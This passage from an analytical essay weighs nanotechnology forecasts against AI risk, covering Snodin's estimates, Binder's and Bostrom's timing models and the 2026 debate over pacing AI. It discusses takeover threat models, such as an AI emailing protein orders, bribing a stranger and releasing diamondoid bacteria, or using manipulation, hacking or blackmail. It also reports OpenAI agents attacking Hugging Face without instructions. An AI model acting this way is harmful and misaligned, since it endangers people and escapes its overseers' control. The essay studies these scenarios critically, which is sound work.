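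One reader answered seriously that arguments about AI risk often gain authority from mathematics without being as reliable as mathematics. Multiplying a probability by a number of lives is valid, but it doesn't make the probability reliable. The author agreed that people judge their own informal forecasts badly, and compared them to amateur investors who believe, without checking, that they can beat the market. Back in character, the author insisted that the reasoning about tiny probabilities was "completely sound" and that it proved rich donors should send the money.

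The satire targets the step from "this might save the future" to "this deserves almost any amount of money", which goes wrong when nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10⁴⁰ from zero. It does not refute Bostrom's argument about the order of arrival, which uses ordinary probabilities such as 10 or 30 per cent. Yudkowsky did not rely on tiny probabilities in 1999 either, when he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance.

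Readers of Yudkowsky's essay on his own folly had already argued about this in 2008. Phil Goetz compared the case for friendly AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven is reason enough to be a Christian. Nick Tarleton replied that the wager fails because it gives no strong reason to think Christianity much more probable than an opposite religion in which only non-Christians are saved, a problem he thought the case for friendly AI did not have. Tim Freeman preferred to cap how good any outcome can be, so that a small enough probability always counts for little.

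A rush to build AI does worse on Tarleton's test than careful research into making AI friendly. The opposite possibility is that the rush produces an AI that kills everyone, which Yudkowsky came to think was the likely result. If a hurried project has a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving the future and a 2 in 10⁴⁰ chance of destroying it, the enormous number of future lives is a very strong reason not to fund it.

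The same reasoning can also justify endless delay. A reader called Alex U pointed out that any invention, even the water wheel, has some chance of leading to humanity's downfall, so people could never build anything until they had proved it completely safe. Shulman answered by comparing risks. The probability of an asteroid impact is fairly well known, and there are clear ways to spend money on reducing it. If the chance of a catastrophe from AI or grey goo were low enough, he wrote, the money should go to preventing asteroid impacts.

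## Forecasts in which AI brings nanotechnology

The plans to build AI before nanotechnology assumed that nanotechnology would be developed independently of AI. Many writers now expect AI to come first and do the research that produces nanotechnology. On this view there is no separate nanotechnology deadline, and forecasting its arrival requires estimating when a sufficiently capable AI will exist and how long it would then need to develop the technology.

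The idea that AI could bring nanotechnology is older than the recent progress in AI. Anissimov, in *Building the Everything Machine*, thought the most direct route to nanofactories might go through smarter-than-human intelligence. Drexler, who made nanotechnology famous, recalled in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) that people could once discuss nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and said the reverse was now true. He expected powerful AI to increase productive capacity enormously, partly through "physics-limited production technology". In a later article, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he called AI "pivotal" and physical technologies "secondary".

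If AI is the main route to nanotechnology, the expected arrival of nanotechnology is not a reason to rush AI, because delaying AI would delay nanotechnology too. The old argument for racing to build superintelligence before nanotechnology then applies only to the chance that nanotechnology arrives without AI's help.

### Snodin's estimates

Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, gave numerical estimates for both possibilities in 2022. He defined advanced nanotechnology as technology that could make a wide range of complex, high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of product within three days. The machines could be softer than Drexler's, and the forecast covers something like a nanofactory, not Porter's replicator.

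80,000 Hours reports his guess that such technology has a 4–5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. Snodin also gave a figure of 1–2 per cent for its arriving by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The two estimates are compatible because the larger one includes the smaller. The rest comes from futures in which transformative AI arrives first:

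0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.03.

The first number is Snodin's chance of transformative AI by 2040. The second is the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at all, for which he gave a range of 20 to 70 per cent. The third is the chance that, if both are true, somebody develops it between the AI's arrival and 2040. Adding this 3 per cent to the 1–2 per cent gives the total.

Someone who knows only the two headline figures could easily misread them. Suppose transformative AI has an even chance of arriving by 2040, and let *x* be the chance of nanotechnology by then if it does. Taking the midpoints of Snodin's ranges,

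0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × *x* = 4.5%,

so *x* is 7.5 per cent. But Snodin's own figure for *x* was 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. He reached the same total with a much lower chance of AI and a much higher chance that the AI would deliver.

He emphasised that his guesses were unstable. His median date, assuming the technology is feasible, was 2110. He also guessed that the field had come about a tenth of the way in 35 years, and at that pace the rest would take 315 years. Even his distant median date would therefore require progress about three and a half times faster than before. Such an acceleration is not absurd, since few people had worked on the problem directly and AI was already helping with protein structures.

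Other guesses were more pessimistic. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2013 that something similar was 100 to 300 years away. One reader of Snodin's estimates put the chance by 2040 without transformative AI below 1 in 10,000, because a small number of researchers would have to make several breakthroughs in a row without the funding that a commercial or military race would bring. Snodin agreed that the field was not on track, but he thought surprisingly quick progress with scanning probes was one of the most likely ways he could be wrong. CBN's published results came after his estimate and might justify raising the 1.5 per cent a little.

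### Replacing the AI forecast

Snodin's 16 per cent for transformative AI is probably the most out of date of his inputs. In July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the first general AI system at October 2032, on a still-open question with about 1,900 participants. If half the probability falls before late 2032, about 75 per cent by 2040 is reasonable.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, found much longer timelines. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. This implies a chance of less than about 40 per cent by 2040, perhaps 30 per cent. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates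 progress.

Neither survey used Snodin's definition of transformative AI, so their figures are approximate substitutes. The table holds the chance of nanotechnology by 2040 without transformative AI at 1.5 per cent and varies the other two inputs.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Nanotechnology by 2040 if AI delivers it 7.5% of the time | If 20% of the time | If 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
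| 16% (Snodin, 2022) | 2.5% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| 30% (slow view, 2026) | 3.3% | 7.1% | 13.1% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 10.8% | 20.8% |
| 75% (fast view, 2026) | 6.0% | 15.4% | 30.4% |

The last column may suit the fast view better than the middle one. An AI that arrives in 2032 would have eight years to develop nanotechnology before 2040, while one that arrives in 2039 would have almost no time. But no forecast about AI can raise the total above the chance that the technology is physically possible.

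The chance of nanotechnology without AI now makes little difference to the forecast. Replacing the 1.5 per cent with the sceptical reader's 1 in 10,000 lowers the middle figure in the 50 per cent row only from 10.8 to 10.0. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what a very capable AI could do in a few years, and some people think it would need only days.

### A nanofactory by email

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes how a sufficiently powerful AI might kill everyone. It gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a crude nanofactory, which builds better machines, and these build "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. The bacteria spread around the world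 on the wind, hide in people's bloodstreams and attack all at once.

Yudkowsky had told versions of this story for years. A comment on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes an older version in which the proteins form an artificial ribosome controlled by sound. The ribosome makes a second generation of machines, which make a third, which make diamondoid nanotechnology. In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, he imagined the whole process taking about a week once a fast-thinking AI could solve the protein folding problem.

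A week is long enough only if almost everything works the first time. Some suppliers advertised a 72-hour turnaround in 2008, so two orders would use up most of the week. If the AI needed a hundred orders, each depending on the results of the one before, the deliveries alone would take 300 days at that rate.

Part of the case for expecting success comes from biology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), repeats the argument from living cells, using algae as its example, and adds that proteins can make hard materials that are not protein. Cells use them to build bone, and plants make enzymes that produce the building blocks of lignin, the tough polymer in wood. This partly answers Jones, who could not see how anyone would get from soft machines to stiff ones. Proteins can direct the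 construction of materials stiffer than themselves, but neither bone nor wood contains atomically precise gears.

The supplement also answers Jones's claim that evolution has probably found nearly the best designs at this scale. Weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, so a small mutation often produces a slightly different protein that still works. A structure held together by strong bonds throughout would give evolution fewer useful variations to try. Evolution also struggles with designs that require several changes at once, whereas engineers can make all the changes deliberately. If five genes are useful only together and each is present in a tenth of the population, just one organism in 100,000 will have all five.

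That is a good reason to think machines better than proteins may exist. But like the older argument from living cells, it gives no date, and the supplement treats development time as a separate question.

### Whether the argument needs nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's general claim is that a sufficiently intelligent system with some way of influencing the world could gain overwhelming power without depending on human infrastructure. He calls nanotechnology the "concrete example I usually use". *AGI Ruin* also mentions an AI that manipulates people, and one that hacks enough computers to build something smarter than itself. If diamondoid bacteria, the nanotechnology in his example, were proved impossible, most of his argument for danger would still hold.

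A commenter on *For FAI* made the same point, saying that an AI might invent any of a dozen powerful technologies and would need only one. This argument is weaker if the same obstacle affects them all. Almost any new weapon requires materials, equipment and tests, so if physical work is slow for nanotechnology, it will probably be slow for many of the alternatives. Manipulation and hacking avoid that problem because they use people and machines that already exist.

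In these forecasts, nanotechnology lets an AI act quickly and without relying on people. An AI that had taken control by manipulation would still need people to run power stations and repair chip factories until it had robots to replace them. It would have a reason to keep many people alive during that time, and they might be able to resist. In his 2018 talk, Drexler observed that any plan to take over the world includes overthrowing the government of China, probably at the first attempt and without knowing what surveillance or AI it has. He thought an intelligent system would not recommend such a plan. Diamondoid bacteria are frightening partly because they would remove the difficulty of overthrowing such a government.

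Nanotechnology matters more to Yudkowsky's account of how a good AI might save the world. He thinks the first group with a powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is an AI that builds nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to run AI. He does not propose doing this, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. He expects five other groups to have world-destroying AI two years after the first. If an AI needs ten years to develop nanomachines, the first group will need another way to stop the others.

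### Waiting for experiments

The main objection to the fast scenario is that reasoning cannot replace experiments. *Contra EY*, a LessWrong reply to *AGI Ruin*, discusses whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. Other critics on the site argued that published nanoscale research comes from different laboratories with different equipment, and may not contain the information needed to choose the right sequence of steps. A superintelligence might list every possibility consistent with the data and still not know which one is true.

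Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. Another page of their supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but with the hour of shopping the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes.

The same arithmetic applies to nanotechnology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people would need 80 years to develop it, with 70 years spent on thinking and design and ten on building equipment and waiting for results. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than a person, which would reduce the 70 years to less than three days. The ten years of physical work would remain, so the whole project would go only about eight times faster. To finish in a year, the AI would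 also have to make the physical work about ten times faster. To finish in a week, it would have to make that work more than 500 times faster.

The supplement lists several ways to do this. An AI might find the answer in existing data, use a quicker test, or run many unreliable tests at once. It could ask a laboratory for one bacterium that makes all the drugs it wants to study, instead of ordering them one by one. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is correct. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a person would experience a three-day delivery as about 82 years, and could use that time to plan the next experiment.

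These are real savings, but the historical examples are less convincing. The supplement cites the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years instead of the planned 15 and finished $300 million under budget. The time saved was modest, although most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better equipment. The supplement also notes that careful thinkers could accept Einstein's general relativity before the eclipse observations of 1919, because it already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein was looking for a simple law, whereas chemists already know the laws that govern their molecules and struggle to work out what those laws imply for a particular arrangement of atoms.

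Its best example is the space probe. Engineers cannot find a working design by launching one variant after another, so they spend years getting the design right, and many probes succeed on the first mission. This shows that careful thought can replace a lot of trial and error. But engineers test a probe's parts in vacuum chambers and on vibrating tables before launch, and many of those parts have flown before. Diamondoid machines have no comparable stock of tested parts.

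### Doing the chemistry on a computer

An AI could avoid many experiments if it could calculate their results. But titotal, whose review of diamond mechanosynthesis found very little laboratory work, has argued that computational science has limits that greater intelligence will not remove.

The difficulty is that electrons affect one another. An exact description of *N* electrons depends on 3*N* coordinates at once, because each electron has a position in three dimensions. Recording the description at just ten points along each coordinate takes

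10^(3*N*)

numbers. Benzene, a ring of six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, has 42 electrons, so a complete record would contain 10¹²⁶ numbers. There are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The computing needed for one of the most accurate standard methods grows with the seventh power of the system's size. Doubling the number of atoms takes 2⁷, or 128, times as much computing, and a computer a million times faster could handle a system only about seven times larger. Faster methods scale much better but make larger errors. The simplest versions of the most popular one predict only about half the measured band gap of silicon, the energy gap that makes it useful for electronics. Silicon is among the best-studied materials, but a designer working with unfamiliar structures would not know in advance which errors mattered.

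The best reply is that an exact solution is unnecessary. Making one bond depends mainly on the nearby atoms, so an AI could simulate the reaction site without simulating the whole factory. Programs trained on accurate calculations can also approximate their results for thousands of atoms with a small fraction of the computation. And we can't infer how long future methods will take from the time today's best method takes.

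Protein folding supports this reply. *AGI Ruin* recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict protein shapes without planet-sized computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of most proteins well, without solving the equations for their electrons.

However, AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. No such collection exists for diamondoid machinery, and CBN's carbon paper reports only about 350 attempts to place carbon on prepared silicon. An AI working with diamond would probably have to collect most of the relevant data itself. This makes the first stage of Yudkowsky's scenario, a working device made of proteins, much more believable than the later ones.

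### How much could a million superintelligences test?

titotal and a commenter discussed this question without resolving it. The commenter suggested spreading one's uncertainty over orders of magnitude of research effort. For illustration, suppose each tenfold increase beyond what people have already done has a 5 per cent chance of being the one that succeeds, if the earlier ones failed. After *k* tenfold increases, the chance of success is

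1 − 0.95^*k*.

The answer depends on what counts as research. Suppose people have put 1,000 years of work into the problem. A million AIs, each thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, would do 10 billion years of thinking in one year. That is seven tenfold increases (*k* = 7), for which the formula gives a 30 per cent chance. But if research is measured in experiments, and the AIs could run only a hundred times as many as people have run, *k* is 2 and the chance is about 10 per cent. The two sides disagreed mostly about how much extra thinking is worth one extra experiment, which the formula does not specify.

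titotal doubted that a million superintelligences could do it within a year using the resources available on Earth, because building enough laboratories might take longer than that. The scenario also has a problem of timing. An AI that means to defeat humanity with nanotechnology has to develop it before it controls the world's factories. titotal suggested that someone try modelling a more realistic case, such as an AI that blackmails the dictator of a small country into starting a research programme. The commenter replied that an AI might take over by other means and develop nanotechnology afterwards. That could well be true, but nanotechnology would then be a result of the takeover and could not explain how it happened.

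Few people have done the modelling that titotal asked for. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody estimates how long an AI of a given ability would need to develop a particular technology. It proposes stating the AI's abilities, for example that it can replace any remote worker while running on a single high-end chip, and then estimating the time and resources it would need. The essay argues that this work deserves more effort if very rapid AI progress might begin within a few years. For nanotechnology, the estimate would have to include how many scanning probes or automated chemistry laboratories the AI could use, since a shortage of equipment would probably limit progress long before a shortage of ideas.

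### A century of progress in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, make the most detailed case for a middle position. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years or less.

Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the number of AIs of a given ability that companies could run grows about 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think AI will probably match all human research effort within two decades. After that, total effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative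 scenario, in which the growth of AI slows considerably, total effort grows about ten-million-fold.

One of their several replies to the worry about experiments is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance rapidly even if medicine didn't advance at all. That defends their claim about a century of progress in general, but it is no reason to expect a century of progress in a field that depends on slow laboratory work, such as nanotechnology. They themselves expect such fields to advance less explosively.

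Their other replies are more relevant. With so much AI thinking available, people could devote the equivalent of millions of years to choosing and designing the most informative experiments. Investors would have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories. Human workers could run these at first, under AI direction, and robots could take over later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect robots to build factories that build more robots, with output doubling every few years or even every few months. This would remove titotal's objection about infrastructure, but only once the robots existed in large numbers.

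*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists APM among the destructive technologies that an intelligence explosion could produce, with synthetic biology as one possible route to it, but gives no date. Combining the argument with Snodin's median gives a rough date. If nanotechnology is feasible and would otherwise arrive in 2110, then 78 years of work remain in 2032, the Metaculus date for general AI. At ten times the normal speed, that work would take about eight years and finish around 2040. If experiments limited the acceleration to a factor of three, it would take 26 years and finish in 2058. If the acceleration started in 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median, the work would finish in 2056 at ten times the normal speed and in 2070 at three times.

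These dates are probably somewhat early, because Snodin's 2110 already allowed for some help from AI. They also depend on the technology working. But they show that someone can reject the idea that nanotechnology could arrive within a week and still expect it within a few decades of general AI.

### AI in the laboratory so far

The best recent evidence comes from biology, where AI systems already have good data and automated equipment. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, starting from a small natural virus with about 5,400 letters of DNA. They tested around 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

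Both sides can cite this result. About 95 per cent of the designs failed, so the AI had not learned to predict what would work and still needed laboratory tests. But the 300 designs were a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of that length, and the researchers could test them in batches. A success rate of one in twenty would be a serious obstacle to a plan that depended on a single delivery of proteins to a stranger who mixes them in a beaker, but it is a minor one when researchers can easily try more designs.

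In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on an automated laboratory in which the language model GPT-5 chose experiments to find a cheaper way to make a protein using machinery taken from cells. The laboratory tried more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and reduced the cost by 40 per cent. As Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, an AI that learns from about 6,000 tests at a time needs relatively few rounds. However, GPT-5 was improving an established process with known ingredients, in a laboratory that people had already built for the purpose.

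Microscopes that place a few carbon atoms at a time cannot yet run thousands of mechanosynthesis experiments at once. For AI to bring diamondoid nanotechnology quickly, somebody would first have to build equipment that can, or find a route through proteins that makes the microscopes unnecessary. Forecasters estimating the delay between powerful AI and nanotechnology would do better to watch for either of those developments than for another increase in AI's thinking speed.

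## What nanotechnology timelines mean for AI safety priorities

Estimates of when dangerous nanotechnology could arrive could affect what AI safety researchers work on, how many people should work on nanotechnology instead, and whether AI developers should slow down. Current estimates should make almost no difference to the choice of research or the speed of AI development. They matter more for how many people should work on nanotechnology, although the number of people involved is small.

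### Choosing research under a deadline

A deadline rules out work that can't finish in time, and extra people help only with tasks they can do in parallel. Suppose a project needs 40 person-years of work, five of which must be done in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Seven people could finish in ten years and 35 people in six, but no number of people could finish in less than five. Anyone who believed Porter's deadline, three years away, should choose a shorter project instead. Someone with a deadline in 2040 should start on the sequential steps now, since hiring more people later won't speed them up.

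Porter wants human scientists to start studying human decision-making at once, but this approach is poorly suited to a short deadline. They would have to find out how people make decisions before they could idealise the result, and neuroscience advances slowly.

Research on how humans decide could still be worth doing, whenever nanotechnology arrives, because it can go on alongside AI work and even partial results would give people something to check an AI's conclusions against. In practice, developers have mostly trained their models on human writing and people's ratings of the models' answers, without any theory of how humans decide.

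AI sets a much tighter deadline for this research than nanotechnology does. The forecasts discussed in the previous section imply a 30 to 75 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040, while Snodin gives a 1–2 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology will arrive by then without transformative AI. A safety project that produces results only in 2040 could easily be too late, but nanotechnology is very unlikely to be the reason. A researcher who ignored nanotechnology altogether would overestimate the project's value by about 2 per cent at most.

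### From equal billing to one full-time worker

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that nanotechnological weapons would cause human extinction before 2100, the same as for superintelligent AI. The median was 1 per cent for nuclear war and 0.5 per cent for a nanotechnology accident. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, so they were not typical, but anyone who allocated effort in proportion to their answers would have given nanotechnology about as much attention as AI.

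By 2015, Open Philanthropy was much less sure what a funder could usefully do. It interviewed five people and considered funding policy research, laboratory work, someone to monitor the field, or meetings to establish whether APM is feasible. It thought policy research might be better left until experts agreed more about feasibility and timing. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, but Open Philanthropy did not know whether faster progress would be good or bad.

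Safety researchers also had little to work on. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making APM safe, although AI safety already had several. He suggested designing nanofactories that could make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. The idea sounds sensible, but its details are hard to work out when nobody knows how the factories will work.

80,000 Hours lists APM as a problem it "sometimes" recommends working on, below its top priorities. It cites Snodin's estimate that the equivalent of about one person was working full-time on nanotechnology strategy in 2022, and says there should be at least two or three. It ranks the problem lower partly because APM may not be feasible, work on it now may be too early to make a difference, and publicity might speed up the technology.

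Snodin wanted two or three people to be spending at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy within three years. For someone equally suited to nanotechnology strategy, AI safety, AI governance and biological risk, he ranked nanotechnology a bit below the other three. He expected a long and visible period of development before the technology became dangerous, so most of the work could wait. But some of the groundwork might have to be done in sequence, so a few people could start on it now.

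He proposed asking what people would do if they knew advanced nanotechnology was coming in 2032, and keeping the answers as a plan in case timelines suddenly shortened. He also proposed projects to make better forecasts and to list the laboratories and breakthroughs most worth watching.

Some evidence already suggests that monitoring can work. In 2022, Snodin named a project at Canadian Bank Note (CBN) as one of the two main recipients of well-directed funding for the technology, more than three years before CBN's first paper on its new microscope. An observer could therefore know that the work existed, though not how well it was going. Useful future warning signs would be a tool that reloads itself thousands of times without failing, or a machine that builds a working part for another machine. Snodin also suggested watching for relevant academics who suddenly stop publishing.

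A simple model gives a sense of how much effort the date justifies. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people working on a technology makes its arrival safer by the same amount, and that AI and nanotechnology would be equally dangerous if they arrived. The best split is then proportional to their chances of arriving. With a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040 and a 1.5 per cent chance of nanotechnology without it, nanotechnology should get

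1.5 / (1.5 + 50) ≈ 0.03,

or three people in every hundred. If its chance rose to 10 per cent, its share would rise to about 17 per cent.

At least several hundred people now work on AI safety, so three per cent of them would be more than the two or three people Snodin and 80,000 Hours had in mind. Starting with two or three still seems reasonable, because there are few useful projects and the work can expand if warning signs appear. A better forecast of nanotechnology would be more useful for deciding on staffing than for the other two decisions.

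### Why interest faded

Missed dates and a lack of funding probably contributed to the decline in interest after about 2010. The organisations focused on molecular manufacturing were also so small that a few departures could leave almost no one in the field. In 2022, Snodin knew of no recent relevant work from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology or the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing.

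Academics had their own reasons to avoid the subject. Open Philanthropy reports that researchers in responsible innovation, who study how society should handle new technology, knew about the dispute between Drexler and Smalley. They saw it as a warning against focusing on technologies in the distant future. A young researcher who took up the subject would therefore have risked being associated with an embarrassing episode.

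Meanwhile, AI began to progress rapidly, especially after neural networks started winning image recognition contests in 2012. People who worried about powerful new technologies could now study real systems instead of designs on paper, and many of them came to expect nanotechnology only as a product of AI. Missed dates and lack of funding probably explain the initial decline of interest in nanotechnology better than AI does, but AI explains why that interest didn't return.

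Part of this change was justified. After 18 years of enormous progress in AI and no nanofactory, it would be strange to weight the two dangers equally, as the respondents did in 2008. But the decline in attention to nanotechnology is weak evidence about how dangerous it is, because hardly anybody re-examined the question before moving on.

### A tenth of a per cent a year

The condition for waiting, worked out earlier, compares the yearly risk from sources other than AI with the safety gained from another year of work. Snodin's estimate of 1–2 per cent, spread over the 14 years to 2040, is about 0.1 per cent a year. His larger estimate of 4–5 per cent doesn't belong in the calculation because it includes nanotechnology that AI brings about.

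Even 0.1 per cent a year overstates the risk, because it is the chance that nanotechnology arrives, not that it destroys civilisation. If one arrival in ten were fatal, the risk would be 0.01 per cent a year. Even if every arrival were fatal, the risk would be far below the 2.8 per cent a year that would have justified building superintelligence at once in the earlier example.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asks how low the risk from AI should be before people stop waiting. Suppose safety work reduces that risk at a steady rate *g* and the outside risk is *h* a year. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk from AI falls below

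*h* / (*h* + *g*).

Binder's example sets *h* at 0.1 per cent and *g* at 10 per cent a year, which gives a threshold of about 1 per cent. Coincidentally, the result for nanotechnology is the same if every arrival is fatal. The table keeps *g* at 10 per cent and varies the outside risk.

| Outside danger | Risk per year | Build once the risk from AI is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology on Snodin's estimate, one arrival in ten fatal | 0.01% | 0.1% |
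| The same, every arrival fatal | 0.1% | 1% |
| All dangers except AI, from the 2008 survey | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| A 13% chance of fatal nanotechnology by 2040 | 1% | 9% |
| A 50% chance of fatal nanotechnology by 2040 | 5% | 33% |

The third row shows that nanotechnology is only one of the dangers people face while they wait. The median respondent in 2008 put the total risk of extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent. Removing the 5 per cent for AI and treating the dangers as independent leaves about 15 per cent, or 0.17 per cent a year. Nanotechnological weapons made up about a third of that. A complete calculation would also include the risk from careless rivals, which could be much larger than all the others combined.

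Nanotechnology would have to be far closer and deadlier to reverse the advice against building superintelligence now. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 30 per cent, building now makes sense in this model only if fatal nanotechnology has at least about a 45 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. If nanotechnology had only a one-in-ten chance of being fatal once it arrived, its arrival within a decade would have to be almost certain.

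Laplace's rule comes closer to this than Snodin does. Under the rule, Porter's forecast had a 7 per cent chance of coming true in its last three years, or a little over 2 per cent a year. If the arrival of nanotechnology were always fatal, the threshold would rise to about 19 per cent. But the rule doesn't account for current laboratory progress, so it is a poor guide to the next three years.

The advice also changes if safety work achieves very little. If it reduced the risk from AI by only 0.2 per cent of its current value each year, even an outside risk of 0.1 per cent would justify building superintelligence at a 33 per cent risk. The outside risk might also grow during a long wait for safer AI, because existing AI systems could help chemists develop nanotechnology. Snodin listed such help as one reason nanotechnology might arrive sooner than he forecast.

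Governments may use a different *h* from the one that is best for humanity. Binder points out that most actors care especially about their own survival, so they will accept larger gambles. A government that saw a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed would launch a superintelligence once the risk fell to 9 per cent. If a new safety technique lowered the risk from 12 to 8 per cent, that government would launch, even though humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1 per cent. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to build a nanofactory might make the same mistake.

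### Ordinary deaths as a reason for speed

When Bostrom argued in 2002 and 2014 for getting superintelligence early, nanotechnology was prominent among the dangers he said superintelligence could remove. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) bases its case for speed mainly on ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

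He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, which is a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. This is 25 times the chance that nanotechnology arrives. A successful superintelligence would lower the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In his simplest model, the best time to wait before launching is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

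where *p* is the risk from AI today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch.

With a 30 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait is about 4.5 years. Adding 0.1 percentage points to *m*₀ for nanotechnology, on the assumption that its arrival would certainly kill everyone, shortens the wait by less than four months. If its arrival had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the wait would be about twelve days shorter.

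At the end of the 4.5 years, the risk from AI would still be about 19 per cent, while in Binder's example it is best to wait until the risk is about 1 per cent. They differ because Bostrom considers only people who already exist, for whom another decade of ordinary deaths is a very large loss. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival can leave most of those deaths out of *h*, because humanity survives them. This disagreement about values affects the best launch date far more than any plausible forecast of nanotechnology.

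Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a note to the forum version, he adds that he set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that it "might never get done". This is a serious omission for anyone using the paper to decide how fast to develop AI. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

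The paper recommends moving quickly only until AI is capable enough to be called AGI, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest at that point, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. He warns that pausing too early could waste public support, drive development underground or let hardware improve so much that later progress becomes explosive. He also notes that a pause leaves people exposed for longer to dangers unrelated to AI. These would include nanotechnology, though he doesn't single it out.

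### The 2026 debate about pacing AI

The argument over speed became much more public in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on limits among democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not propose to stop training models.

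Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much from the weak models they had. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. In terms of the waiting condition, a year of delay now reduces risk more than it would have in 2023. He and Bostrom agree that safety work is most productive on capable systems, but Amodei thinks such systems already exist.

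Amodei's reasons for not stopping AI development have little to do with older fears about nanotechnology. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly increase economic growth. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up dated November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons there are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks people can build it safely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

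National rivalry is also the main theme among opponents. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance. Although one government fears losing its lead and the other fears being kept behind, both objections make it harder for either country to slow down alone.

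Elon Musk endorsed the general idea but doubted that research would slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would limit misuse by customers but do less to prevent accidents inside the companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents in OpenAI's own evaluation.

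Arguments for building superintelligence soon now cite the threat of a rival country or company, where Yudkowsky in 2000 cited nanotechnology. Cures, growth and rivalry would still be reasons for speed if molecular nanotechnology were impossible. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk from AI. On Snodin's estimate, two more years would add at most 0.2 percentage points of risk from nanotechnology, or 0.02 if its arrival had a one-in-ten chance of being fatal.
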